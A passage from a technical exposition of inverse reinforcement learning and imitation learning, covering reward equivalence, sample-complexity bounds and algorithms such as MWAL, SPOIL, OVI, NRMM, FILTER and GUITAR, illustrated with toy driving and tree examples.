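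Rewards that are equivalent in one environment can favour different behaviour in another. If ice makes half of all attempted lane changes fail, the car still loses 1 for each attempt to move left but often doesn't gain it back later, so the added terms now discourage changing lanes. A fitted reward may therefore transfer badly to new conditions even if it explains the old behaviour perfectly.

An extreme case is the reward r(s, a) = α ln π_E(a|s), which is largest for the actions the expert takes most often. By backward induction, V is zero in every state because the expert's action probabilities sum to 1, so the soft-optimal policy is the expert's own. Every policy that gives all actions positive probability has such a reward. Fitting a reward of this form is the same as behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood, even with random transitions and finite data. To learn more than the expert's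 action probabilities, the learner has to restrict the reward, for instance to a weighted sum of a few features.

### How many demonstrations the fit needs

To guarantee error ε, MWAL needs a number of trajectories that grows as 1/ε², so its guaranteed error shrinks as 1/√m with m trajectories. Bounds on the excess loss of a fitted reward shrank at the same rate until Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improved the rate to 1/m for rewards linear in k features.

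The improvement comes from the curvature of the loss. Let Δ be the error in the expert's estimated feature expectations, which is of order 1/√m. This error adds the term −w·Δ to the loss, like tilting a bowl. If C is the matrix of second derivatives at the bottom, the lowest point moves by about C⁻¹Δ, and the true loss there is higher by about

½ ΔᵀC⁻¹Δ,

which is of order 1/m. An argument that ignores the curvature can only bound the excess by the size of the tilt, which is of order 1/√m. The proof also has to show that the curvature cannot change abruptly near the bottom. It does this by bounding the third derivative of the loss in terms of the second.

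Under the theorem, the excess KL divergence between trajectory distributions and the squared parameter error, (ŵ − w∗)ᵀC(ŵ − w∗), both shrink as 1/m with high probability, given enough trajectories. Here ŵ is the fitted weight vector and w∗ is the one that unlimited data would give. The parameter error itself shrinks as 1/√m. If no reward in the class explains the expert exactly, w∗ gives the reward that comes closest in KL divergence.

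If transitions are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for a reward in the class, the expected KL divergence is about k/(2m) for large m. In the example with true weights (2, 1), each demonstration shows one choice among the four options. After 100 demonstrations, the learner can predict the expert's choices well, with an expected divergence of about 0.01, but it knows the weights only roughly, with standard errors of about 0.44 and 0.48.

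The uncertainty is mostly about the overall size of the weights. The features of A, B and C have similar sums, between 0.9 and 1.1, so raising both weights together barely changes the choices among them. It mainly changes how often the expert picks D, which happens in fewer than 9% of demonstrations. The matrix C therefore gives less weight to errors in overall size. An error of 0.5 in the same direction on both weights adds 0.014 to the squared parameter error, compared with 0.081 for errors of 0.5 in opposite directions.

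Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound of order αk/m on the squared parameter error, which matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors when transitions are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal. The bound holds even if the learner already knows that the true weights lie in some small region. The proof places at least 8ᵏ candidate weight vectors so close together that a learner can't reliably tell them apart from m trajectories. The constant is only about 0.00015, so the bound settles the rate but gives little guidance on how many demonstrations a project needs. Random transitions add noise to the expert's feature totals, and the upper and lower bounds may no longer match.

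Nearly perfect experts are also hard to fit. If an expert always chooses A, the fitted weights grow without limit, because no finite weights give the other options zero probability. The theorem prevents this by limiting the length of the weight vector, but that limit then determines how large the fitted weights are.

### The average reward

The reward player need not minimise L directly. Let both players use learning rules for T rounds, and let w̄ be the average of the reward weights. The argument that bounded the duality gap also gives

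L(w̄) − min_w L(w) ≤ (reward player's regret + policy player's regret) / T.

L(w̄) is the average payoff per round that the best fixed policy would have received against the reward player's past weights. The minimum, min_w L(w), is at least the average payoff per round that the policies played would have received against the reward player's best fixed weights.

With the entropy bonus, averaging the weights therefore gives a meaningful estimate. When transitions are deterministic, dividing the right-hand side by α bounds how much the average reward's KL divergence on the observed data exceeds the minimum. Without the bonus, α is zero, so we can't divide by it. The inequality still holds, but it shows only that w̄ is close to an equilibrium strategy for the reward player.

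If the policy player computes a soft-optimal policy every round, its regret is at most zero. The reward player can keep its regret to order √T with projected gradient steps, so the excess loss shrinks as 1/√T. Reducing it to the statistical error of order 1/m takes on the order of m² rounds. Recomputing the policy that many times may take a lot of computation, so low-regret policy updates that need less computation are useful.

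### Three different targets

How many demonstrations are enough depends on what the learner is for.

| Target | Error | Rate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do as well as the expert | Shortfall in value under the true reward | 1/√m | The true reward is in the class |
| Reproduce the expert's trajectories | Excess KL divergence | 1/m | Some reward in the class explains the behaviour well |
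| Identify the reward up to equivalence | Squared parameter error | 1/m | The expert is soft-optimal for a reward in the class |

The slower rate in the first row does not mean that target is harder, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so a divergence of 0.01 can correspond to a difference in value of order 0.1. The first target also needs weaker assumptions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the shortfall is at most α times the range of possible entropies, plus twice the largest error in the expert's estimated value under any reward in the class. The expert does not have to be soft-optimal, and the learner can set α to 1/√m or less, even zero, without losing the rate. They add that for some problems the worst-case error of behavioural cloning grows exponentially with episode length, whereas this bound does not as long as the value estimates are accurate.

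The targets can also call for different policies. For the expert with true weights (2, 1), the values are:

| Policy | Value under the true reward |
|---|---|
| The expert, or a learner who reproduces the expert's choices | 1.51 |
| The optimal mixed policy in the demonstration game | 1.70 |
| The best policy for the correctly identified reward (always A) | 1.90 |

Identifying the reward helps most because the learner can then drop the entropy bonus and avoid the expert's random mistakes. After 100 demonstrations, the estimate is usually accurate enough to do this, although a normal approximation suggests that about one learner in 25 would wrongly prefer B to A.

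That gain depends on the soft-optimal model of the expert being right. Suppose the earlier expert with feature expectations (0.4, 0.4) cares only about feature 1 but is unskilled. The entropy method fits weights of (0, 0), which make all four policies equally good, so the fitted reward can't be used to improve on the expert. The optimal mixed policy in the demonstration game still beats this expert by 0.144, even though the game's equilibrium weights are also wrong.

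## Updating the policy by multiplicative weights instead of replanning

MWAL solves a complete planning problem in every round, although the reward usually changes only slightly between rounds. The policy player can instead use multiplicative weights to revise its existing policy a little each round, which requires evaluating that policy but not finding the best one.

### Who learns and who best-responds

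In MWAL, the reward player learns from round to round and the policy player best-responds. In the reverse arrangement, the policy player learns and the reward player picks the worst reward for the latest policy. Both players can also learn at once. The reward player learns in Syed and Schapire's pseudocode, but some later papers, including *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023), list MWAL among the methods in which the policy player learns.

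A policy player that learns can still have to replan at every step. In one version that Swamy and colleagues describe, the policy player finds the best policy for the average of all past rewards, with an entropy bonus. This is a no-regret rule, but every step requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. To avoid replanning, the policy player needs a rule whose individual steps take little computation.

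### Multiplicative weights in every state

Running multiplicative weights over whole policies would take 4¹⁰⁰ weights in a problem with 100 states and 4 actions. A separate copy of the rule in each state, with the A available actions as its options, takes only 400. Each copy needs a gain for every action. The immediate reward will not do, because an action also affects which states come next. The action value includes both effects:

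Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V^π(s′)].

Here V^π(s′) is the value of following policy π from the next state s′. In round j, the policy player computes the action values Qⱼ of its current policy πⱼ under the current reward, and then sets

πⱼ₊₁(a|s) = πⱼ(a|s) exp(η Qⱼ(s, a)) / Σ_b πⱼ(b|s) exp(η Qⱼ(s, b)).

The exponent is positive because action values are gains, not losses.

On the toy motorway with weights (0.5, 0.5), the reward is 0.6 in the right lane and 0.4 in the left. Suppose the car starts with a policy that picks each action half the time. In the right lane, staying is worth 5.19 and changing is worth 5.01. With η = 1, the update multiplies the odds of staying by exp(0.18) ≈ 1.197, so the probability of staying rises from 0.5 to 0.545. In this example the difference stays at 0.18 in every round, so after ten rounds the probability is 0.858 and the policy's value has risen from 5.10 to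 5.74. A planner would have immediately found the policy of always keeping right, which is worth 6.

As η grows, the update approaches policy iteration, a standard planning method that switches to the highest-valued action in every state and then evaluates the new policy. Large steps are therefore best if the reward is fixed, but in the demonstration game the reward keeps changing, and play can cycle if both players best-respond.

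### Why low regret in each state is enough

The copies are not independent. A change of action in one state alters how often the learner reaches the others, and it also alters their action values. The performance difference lemma makes it possible to analyse each state separately anyway. For any two policies π and π′,

V(π′) − V(π) = Σ x′(s, a) [Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)],

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs and x′ is the occupancy measure of π′. To prove it, follow a trajectory of π′ and add up

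γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + γV^π(sₜ₊₁) − V^π(sₜ)]

over all time steps. The value terms cancel in pairs, leaving the trajectory's total reward minus V^π(s₀). The expected value of each bracket, given the state and action, is Q^π(sₜ, aₜ) − V^π(sₜ), so taking expectations gives the lemma.

For instance, let π be the weaving policy and π′ the policy of keeping right. For a car that will weave afterwards, staying in the right lane for one step is worth 5.147 and changing lanes is worth 5.053, a difference of 0.0947. Keeping right takes the better action for 10 discounted steps, for a total gain of 0.947, which is exactly 6 − 5.053.

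Now let π′ be the expert's policy and π the learner's policy in round j. Writing x_E(s) for the expert's discounted visits to state s and Vⱼ for value under that round's reward, the lemma gives

Vⱼ(π_E) − Vⱼ(πⱼ) = Σₛ x_E(s) Σₐ (π_E(a|s) − πⱼ(a|s)) Qⱼ(s, a).

Because the expert's visits are the same in every round, we can first sum over the rounds within each state, which gives the regret of that state's copy against the expert's action probabilities. If the formula used the learner's visits, the weights on the states would change from round to round, and low regret in each state would no longer guarantee a small total.

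Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, prove that the regret in each state after K rounds is at most

ln(A)/η + ηK/(2(1 − γ)²),

provided that the action values lie between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ). This is the earlier bound ln(n)/η + ηT/8 after rescaling. The action values span a range of 2/(1 − γ) instead of 1, and the second term grows with the square of the range. The expert's visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the policy player's regret over the whole decision process is at most 1/(1 − γ) times this bound, however many states there are. The expert may even use a policy that depends on the past, because some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure.

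The best learning rate is η = (1 − γ)√(2 ln A / K). With γ = 0.9 and 4 actions, this rate guarantees that the policy player's average regret is at most 1 in discounted total reward after about 27,700 rounds. For comparison, MWAL's published guarantee for 10 features requires solving about 9,300 planning problems. In a small problem with known transitions, replanning may well take less computation. The gradual update is more attractive when exact planning is impractical, either because there are too many states or the learner has to discover the transitions by acting.

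### Splitting the learner's shortfall

Let w∗ be the true reward weights, wⱼ the reward player's weights in round j, and μⱼ the learner's feature expectations. The learner's total shortfall against the expert splits into two sums:

Σⱼ w∗·(μ_E − μⱼ) = Σⱼ wⱼ·(μ_E − μⱼ) + Σⱼ (wⱼ − w∗)·(μⱼ − μ_E).

The sum with wⱼ alone is the policy player's regret against the expert, under the rewards it actually faced. The sum with wⱼ − w∗ compares the reward player's choices with the true weights, so it is at most the reward player's regret. The reward player, however, sees only an estimate μ̂_E from finitely many demonstrations. Allowing for this gives

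total shortfall ≤ policy regret + reward regret + 2K max_w |w·(μ̂_E − μ_E)|.

The error in μ̂_E counts twice, as it did in MWAL's guarantee.

| Who learns | Policy regret | Reward regret | Policy player's work in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward player only, as in MWAL | At most zero | Order √K | Plan |
| Policy player only | Order √K | At most zero | Evaluate and update |
| Both | Order √K | Order √K | Evaluate and update |

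Dividing by K gives the average shortfall per round. The two regrets then shrink as 1/√K, but the error from finite demonstrations stays the same, and only more demonstrations can reduce it.

The policy player's regret bound holds against any fixed policy, not just the expert's. So if the reward player is restricted to MWAL's non-negative weights, a policy player using multiplicative weights keeps the guaranteed advantage v∗ over the expert, minus the same errors.

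### Learning while interacting

In *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) have both players learn in an environment with unknown transitions. They measure performance during learning, which matters, for example, for a car that learns on real roads. An episode lasts H steps, and the environment has S states and A actions. A cost between 0 and 1 replaces the reward and can differ for every state, action and time step.

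In each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. Follow the current policy and update the estimated transition probabilities.
2. Compute action values for the current policy, working backwards from the last step and subtracting a bonus from the cost of rarely tried actions.
3. Update the policy by multiplicative weights in every state.
4. Raise the cost of each state-action pair that the learner visits more often than the expert, lower the cost of those it visits less often, and clip the results to between 0 and 1.

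The bonus in step 2 implements optimistic exploration. It lowers the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, so the learner tries them and improves its estimates. Step 4 is projected gradient descent, which suits this set of costs because each entry has its own limits.

With high probability, the total shortfall over K episodes with N expert trajectories is at most of order

√(H⁴S²AK) + K√(H³SA/N),

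leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term covers both players' regrets, and the second comes from finite demonstrations. For 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, bringing each term down to 1 per episode takes about 400 million episodes and 400,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants. The largest possible shortfall is 10, so this is not a demanding target.

The method needs many demonstrations because it assumes so little about the costs. With 4,000 separate costs, the learner has to match the expert's visits almost everywhere. A smaller class of costs would need fewer demonstrations, but Shani and colleagues point out that projecting onto it can be much harder than clipping. Their set of costs includes a cost of zero everywhere, so the guaranteed advantage v∗ is zero and the goal is only to match the expert.

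When Shani and colleagues ran their algorithm with and without its exploration bonus on a small problem, regret was consistently lower with the bonus, even if the learner had first estimated the transitions from the expert's demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng argued in 2005 that an imitator need not explore, because the expert's trajectories already show the transitions that matter, but their guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations for an error of ε. Exploring can require far more interaction in larger problems, and starting episodes from states the expert visited is one way to reduce the amount needed.

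The regret bound is of little use when there are too many states to visit each one repeatedly. A continuous state, such as a car's exact position and speed, never recurs, so a learner has to carry over what it learned from similar states.

### Linear decision processes

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, generalise across states by assuming that the decision process is linear. Each state-action pair has a known vector of d features φ(s, a), and there are unknown vectors m(s′) and w such that

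P(s′|s, a) = φ(s, a)·m(s′) and r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·w.

The learner can then estimate expected future values by linear regression on the transitions it has seen. The policy player updates its policy by multiplicative weights on the estimated action values, and the reward player updates w by projected gradient descent.

The method has two forms of optimistic exploration. One is a bonus of

β √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

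where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all past steps. If every state-action pair has its own feature, this is β/√(n + 1) for a pair tried n times. In the general case, the bonus is large for feature combinations unlike any that the learner has seen.

On its own, this bonus can make the estimated values grow without limit, because each round's estimates feed into the next. Researchers usually clip the estimates, but then storing the policy requires the whole history of past estimates. Moulin and colleagues instead add an artificial "heaven" state that gives the highest possible reward forever. In the learner's model, a poorly explored action has a high probability of leading there, which caps its estimated value. This probability shrinks along with the bonus as the learner gains experience. Storing the policy then requires only one vector of length d and one d-by-d matrix.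 Whenever the determinant of Λ has doubled, the learner resets the policy to uniform and recomputes the bonuses.

The demonstrations need to show only the features that determine the reward, not the expert's actions. A video of a car is an example, since it shows how the car moves but not what the driver does with the pedals. To come within ε of the expert, the method needs about

d³H^(9/2) ln(A)/ε² episodes and W²H²/ε² expert samples,

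up to further logarithmic factors. Here H = 1/(1 − γ), and W limits the length of the reward weights. For d = 10, γ = 0.9, 4 actions and ε = 1, this formula gives about 44 million episodes. Moulin and colleagues also prove that order dH²/ε² interactions are unavoidable without the expert's actions, even with unlimited demonstrations. That is about 1,000 for the same values, so both bounds grow as 1/ε² but they are far apart in d and H.

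Linearity is a strong condition on the transitions, because two state-action pairs with the same features must have the same distribution over next states. The toy motorway's two features, the lane and the room ahead, violate this because they are the same whether the car stays in its lane or changes lanes. The designer may supply separate features for the transitions, and a feature for each possible next lane would solve the problem here. But in a task such as driving in traffic, nobody is likely to know a short list of features that makes the transitions exactly linear.

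### Learning from recorded demonstrations alone

The method in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, called SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning), needs neither interaction nor a model of the transitions. It replaces the reward player with a player who picks action values directly. For a policy π and a function Q, define

L(π, Q) = average over the expert's data of [Q(s, a) − Σ_b π(b|s) Q(s, b)].

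L(π, Q) is how much higher the expert's actions score than the learner's under Q, in the states the expert visited. By the performance difference lemma, L(π, Q^π) is the learner's true shortfall multiplied by 1 − γ, apart from sampling error. Q^π is unknown, but if a class of functions contains it, the largest L(π, Q) over the class is an upper bound on this scaled shortfall.

In each round, the Q player picks the function with the largest L, and the policy player updates by exp(ηQ) in every state. After K rounds, SPOIL returns one of the K policies at random. If Q is linear in d features, the best response has a simple formula. It points in the direction of

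ĝ = average over the expert's data of [φ(s, a) − Σ_b π(b|s) φ(s, b)].

The projection algorithm's reward has a similar form, μ_E − μ̄, but computing μ̄ requires the learner's own trajectories. SPOIL compares actions only in states from the recorded data.

Under the linear assumption, SPOIL needs about d/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) expert samples, up to logarithmic factors, for an error of order ε in discounted total reward. With 10 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that is about 100,000 samples, compared with about 230 from the corresponding formula for MWAL, which requires known transitions and a linear reward. For general function classes, the policy after K rounds depends on K different functions, so the sampling error with m samples is of order √(K/m). Since K has to be of order 1/ε², m has to be of order 1/ε⁴.

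SPOIL's guarantee holds however complicated the expert's policy is, whereas the usual guarantees for behavioural cloning depend on the size of a class of policies that contains the expert's. Moulin and colleagues tested this difference in a random environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only 7 features. One expert was a linear soft-optimal policy and the other was a neural network trained to imitate it. SPOIL did well with both, while cloning the network expert with a network did much worse. Moulin and colleagues chose a simple environment for this test, and acknowledge that behavioural cloning may be better when the environment is complex and the expert is simple.

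SPOIL's weak point is its assumption that the class contains the action values of every policy the learner might produce. Adding functions to the class doesn't necessarily help, because the policy player can then produce new policies whose action values must also be in the class. In effect, the assumption restricts the environment's dynamics.

### When asking the expert helps

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, assume only that the class contains the expert's own action values. Their analysis, published in July, applies the performance difference lemma in the other direction:

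V(π_E) − V(π) = Σₛ x_π(s) Σₐ (π_E(a|s) − π(a|s)) Q^E(s, a),

where Q^E are the expert's action values and x_π(s) are now the learner's visits. Estimating this sum requires the expert's actions in states the learner reaches, so the learner has to be able to ask for them.

The states the learner visits also change whenever its policy does. The OVI algorithm handles this by learning one time step at a time. The states at step h depend only on the policies for earlier steps, which are already fixed. OVI collects states at step h, asks the expert what to do in each, and then runs multiplicative weights over actions against a best-responding Q player, as SPOIL does. The average of the resulting policies becomes the policy for step h.

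A variant called Q-OVI reverses the roles and runs multiplicative weights over the value functions themselves. It starts with a finite list of functions that approximates the whole class. After each query, it updates the weight of every function Q on the list:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η [Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, learner's action)]).

Weight shifts to functions that rate the expert's action above the learner's, and the learner then takes the action that is best under the weighted average. With this reversal, the bound on expert queries grows more slowly as ε shrinks. With 10 steps, 4 actions, 1,000 candidate functions, a total reward of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, OVI's bound is about 10 billion expert queries and Q-OVI's is about 700,000, ignoring constants and further logarithms. But Q-OVI has to update every candidate function, which is impractical for a class such as neural networks.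 If the class is convex, OVI's bound also grows only as 1/ε².

A small example shows why demonstrations alone are not enough under this weaker assumption. At a fork, a driver can take a direct road or a detour through a junction where one turn has loss 0 and the other has loss 1. The expert knows which turn has loss 0, so both roads have the same expert value. The expert always takes the direct road. The class contains two functions, one for each possible zero-loss turn, and both assign the two roads the same value. A policy derived from these values therefore takes each road half the time. The demonstrations never reach the junction, so for at least one of the two possibilities the policy's expected loss is at least 1/4, however many demonstrations there are.

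Behavioural cloning would succeed here by copying the direct road, but it struggles when there are many such forks and the expert takes a different road at each. Viano and colleagues prove that with X forks, any offline method needs on the order of X/ε demonstrations, even though the class still contains only two functions. If the free turn is the same at every junction, OVI needs to query only one of them. SPOIL's stronger assumption fails in this example because the detour is worth less than the direct road for a policy that sometimes takes the wrong turn, and neither function in the class reflects this.

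Viano and colleagues compare what a learner that doesn't know the transitions can achieve with different kinds of prior knowledge. In the table, "enough" means the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class, not with the number of states.

| The learner's class contains | Recorded demonstrations only | Expert answers queries |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | Not enough | Not enough |
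| The expert's action values | Not enough | Enough |
| The expert's policy | Enough | Enough |

The reward alone is not enough to choose actions, because it identifies which states are good but not which actions lead to them. MWAL avoids this problem only because it is given the transition probabilities.

OVI's main practical limitation is that it needs an expert to answer questions during training. Recorded taxi trips cannot supply new answers, and a human driver may find it hard to say what to do in a situation they would never have got into. The expert's values may also be harder to represent than its policy, since they depend on the rewards and transitions as well. In four simulated control tasks, OVI outperformed SPOIL, behavioural cloning and an interactive form of cloning, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

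Asking the expert may be unnecessary if the demonstrations already cover enough of the states. Viano and colleagues prove that SPOIL then works if the expert is optimal and the class contains at least the expert's action values, but they do not consider such coverage easy to achieve in practice. Another variant of OVI collects expert actions in states from both the learner's and the expert's trajectories. It succeeds if either OVI's or SPOIL's assumption holds, and the learner need not know which.

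## The cost of exploration and starting from the expert's states

A learner that doesn't know the transitions has to discover by trial and error which actions lead to reward. A policy player that best-responds may have to repeat this exploration in every round, and one that updates its policy gradually still has to explore. In the worst case, the number of steps needed to explore grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

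### A tree with one rewarding leaf

Let T now be the number of steps in an episode. Swamy and colleagues construct a tree in which each of A actions leads to a different branch, so an episode ends at one of Aᵀ leaves. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Every candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. A learner that starts at the root gets no hint of the right path until it reaches the rewarding leaf, so it may have to try nearly all the leaves. With 4 actions and 20 steps, there are about 1.1 trillion leaves.

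Swamy and colleagues prove that the standard methods need on the order of Aᵀ interactions in this tree to get within half of the best possible value. The result holds whether the policy player responds to the latest reward or to the average of all past rewards. Optimistic exploration does not avoid the problem, because its bounds grow with the number of states and the tree has more states than leaves.

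Imitating the expert in this tree is easy, however, because behavioural cloning would only have to copy the leftmost action. The standard methods need exponential exploration because they use the demonstrations to choose a reward but not to search for a policy.

A learner can use the demonstrations in this search by starting from states the expert visited. If it starts one step before the expert's leaf, where the reward is, it finds the rewarding action in at most 4 tries. It then starts one step earlier, tries each action there and continues with the action it has already found. Working back to the root in this way takes at most 80 tries and 840 steps.

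Starting from the expert's states may cause the learner to miss a better policy that visits other states, but this is acceptable for imitation. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reward player needs only a reward under which the expert outscores the learner, and the expert may be far from optimal under that reward. Searching for the optimum can therefore lead the learner far from the expert's behaviour, and in a different direction each round. The learner's shortfall depends only on the policy player's regret against the expert, so the learner only has to match the expert on average. However, a learner that competes only with the expert no longer has MWAL's guaranteed advantage v∗.

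### Working backwards with MMDP

Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP) applies the same idea when transitions are random and the reward is unknown. It builds a separate policy for each time step, starting with the last. For t = T, T − 1, …, 1, the learner does the following:

1. Start in a state that the expert visited at step t.
2. Take a random action, then follow the policies already chosen for the later steps and record what happens.
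3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 to collect M recordings.
4. Choose the policy πₜ that does best against the worst reward. The payoff compares πₜ's action with the expert's, each followed by the learner's own later policies.

Each of these games concerns a single action, so the learner never searches over whole sequences. If the learner chooses from finite sets of policies Π and rewards F, then with probability at least 1 − δ it can solve one game to within ε using order

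(T³A²/ε²) · log(|Π||F|/δ)

interactions. Here ε is an error in total reward divided by T. The number of recordings M is of order T²A²/ε², up to the logarithm, because total rewards range over order T and reweighting random actions to match a policy can multiply them by A. Each recording lasts up to T steps, which gives the third factor of T. Solving all T games takes order T⁴.

### A single policy with NRMM

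A separate policy for every step is unwieldy in a task with 1,000 steps. No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM) learns one policy for all of them. Each round has five steps:

1. Pick a time step at random and start in a state that the expert visited at that step.
2. Take a random action, then follow the current policy to the end of the episode. Do this M times.
3. Choose the reward under which the expert most outscores the current policy over whole episodes.
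4. Add up this reward along each recording to estimate the action values in the expert's states.
5. Update the policy by a no-regret rule, using the estimates from every round so far.

Multiplicative weights would work for step 5. Swamy and colleagues write the algorithm with follow the leader, regularised by an entropy bonus. In a second version, the reward player also learns from round to round instead of best-responding.

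These are the action values that the performance difference lemma calls for: those of the learner's own policy, in the expert's states.

One round of NRMM requires the same order of interactions as one step of MMDP. The number of rounds N depends on how quickly the policy player's average regret falls, typically at a rate of 1/√N.

### Why errors can grow with the square of the horizon

For both methods, Swamy and colleagues prove that

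V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ ε̄T²,

where ε̄ is the average training error. (If NRMM's reward player also learns, its average regret is added to ε̄.) The learner can depart from the expert at any of T steps, and each departure can affect up to T rewards.

Guaranteeing a total shortfall of at most 1 requires ε̄ = 1/T², which raises MMDP's polynomial bound to order T⁸A². With 4 actions and 20 steps, the bound is about 4 × 10¹¹ even without constants and logarithms, not far below the tree's roughly 10¹² leaves. With 40 steps, it is about 10¹⁴, compared with 10²⁴ leaves.

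Swamy and colleagues' three-row example helps show where the square comes from. At each step, the learner can move up, move down or go straight. The expert always stays in the middle row. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step in the bottom row adds 1 to the loss, and the learner goes down at the first step with probability 0.1 and straight after that. Its average loss is then about 10 per episode. The training error is 0.1 at the first step and zero at the other 99, so it averages 0.001 per step. Multiplying this average by 100² gives the loss of 10.

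The later policies never make a mistake in the middle row, where all their training started, so nothing in their training required them to learn to climb back from the bottom. Swamy and colleagues use a harsher example, a cliff from which the learner can't return, to prove that the square is unavoidable.

MMDP still has an advantage over behavioural cloning because it can prepare for a weakness later in the episode, even though its later policies may not recover from an earlier mistake. Suppose instead that the policy for step 2 goes down with probability 0.1 and all later policies go straight. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's first action and goes straight, so it loses 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 on average. MMDP chooses its first action last, based on how the later policies behave, so it learns to go up first. A slip at step 2 then takes it only to the middle row, and it loses nothing.

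*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that behavioural cloning's error bound can grow linearly with T rather than quadratically. With rewards of up to 1 per step, this holds if the learner fits its policy by maximum likelihood, the expert is deterministic and belongs to the learner's policy class, and all time steps share the same policy parameters. The bound is still quadratic if each step has its own separately fitted policy, and quadratic growth is unavoidable in general for experts who randomise. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to remove the direct effect of episode length, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the horizon.

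### Mixing expert restarts with ordinary ones

FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets) starts from an expert state with probability α and otherwise from a state the learner's own policy has reached. Setting α = 1 gives NRMM, and setting α = 0 gives ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In the three-row example, ordinary episodes would sometimes take the learner to the bottom row, where it could learn to climb back.

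The best policy FILTER finds has a shortfall of at most

min(ε̄T², ε̄_RL T),

where ε̄_RL is the average error over ordinary episodes. The bound is linear in T if this second error is small, but nothing guarantees that a run with, say, α = 0.5 will make it small. Swamy and colleagues explain that low error on a mixture of two sets of states does not easily translate into a useful bound for either set.

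They tested FILTER on five continuous-control tasks, with ten runs per task.

| | Locomotion | Large mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Walker, Hopper, HalfCheetah | Two mazes for a four-legged robot |
| Demonstrations | 25 from a trained expert | A public dataset |
| Random actions forced on the learner | Yes | No |
| Better value of α | 0.5 | 1 |

The random actions made the locomotion tasks harder. Without them, behavioural cloning would have matched the expert with 25 demonstrations. The other baseline was a strengthened form of adversarial imitation with neural networks, which starts every episode from the task's usual starting states. FILTER outperformed both baselines on four of the five tasks and found strong policies with fewer interactions than the adversarial baseline. Lowering α gradually during training worked no better than keeping it at 0.5.

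The maze results are weaker evidence for restarts than they look. When Ren and colleagues reran FILTER on the large mazes, it scored zero. They explain that the strongest 2023 results also relied on hybrid training, which updates the policy on a mixture of expert and learner data. The original appendix describes this setup and the initial training by behavioural cloning. The locomotion tasks are therefore a better test of restarts alone.

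### When the learner can't match the expert

So far, the learner has been able to choose a policy that behaves like the expert's. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, study the case where it can't. For example, a self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to, and a humanoid robot may not be able to jump as high as a person.

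Starting the learner from the expert's states can waste effort or even mislead the learner when it can't do everything the expert did. A robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point. Another robot might reach a state the expert visited, such as holding a peg near a hole, but lack the sense of touch needed to continue as the expert did.

No method can be efficient in every such problem. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues adapt an earlier result showing that, for some classes of C policies, a learner needs on the order of C queries to get close to the best policy. The learner needs this many even if it knows the reward and can ask the expert for action values or start a simulator in any state. With 30 binary choices, C can be about a billion.

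The obstacle is computation, not the number of demonstrations. If the transitions are known, a learner can compare every pair of policies and pick one whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only with the logarithm of C, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of policies, so a million policies require about 500 billion comparisons.

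To make the problem tractable, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues introduce a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. It compares the best action in each of the expert's states with the best that a single available policy can do across all of them:

ε_Π = max over π, r of { E[max_a Q(s, a)] − max_π′ E[Σ_a π′(a|s) Q(s, a)] }.

The expectations are over the expert's states, Q is the action value of policy π under reward r, and π, π′ and r range over the available policies and rewards. The condition holds approximately if ε_Π does not grow with T.

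For example, suppose a gesture means "go" in half of the expert's states and "stop" in the other half, and the car can't see the gesture. If the wrong action loses 1 in later reward, ε_Π is at least 1/2. If it loses 20, ε_Π is at least 10. So the condition allows the learner to act differently from the expert as long as doing so loses little later reward.

Their algorithm, GUITAR (Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Resets), lets the reward player learn by mirror descent with KL divergence. Over a finite list of rewards, this is multiplicative weights. The policy player works backwards from chosen restart states, as in MMDP, but with the current reward held fixed. After n rounds with unlimited expert data, the shortfall is at most

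Tε_Π + T²ε + T√(ln|R| / n),

where ε is the planner's error and |R| is the number of rewards. With 100 steps and 10 rewards, bringing the last term down to 1 takes about 23,000 rounds. More computation also reduces the middle term, but not the first, which depends on what the learner is able to do.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues emphasise that the first term grows only linearly with T. But rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total reward can't exceed T, and the bound is informative only if ε_Π is well below 1. They also acknowledge that the condition doesn't capture whether any policy can recover from a mistake, as in the cliff example.

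### Restarting from other data

If the learner can't behave like the expert, it makes more sense to start from states that the best policy it can follow would visit. That policy is unknown at first, but other recordings may cover its states. For instance, a robot's imperfect attempts contain only states that its body can reach.

Let C_B be the largest ratio between how often the best achievable policy visits a state and how often the extra data contain it. With N expert samples and M extra ones, the extra data improve the misspecification term in the bound, for a given ε_Π, if

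C_B · (1 + √(c/(N + M))) < 1 + √(c/N),

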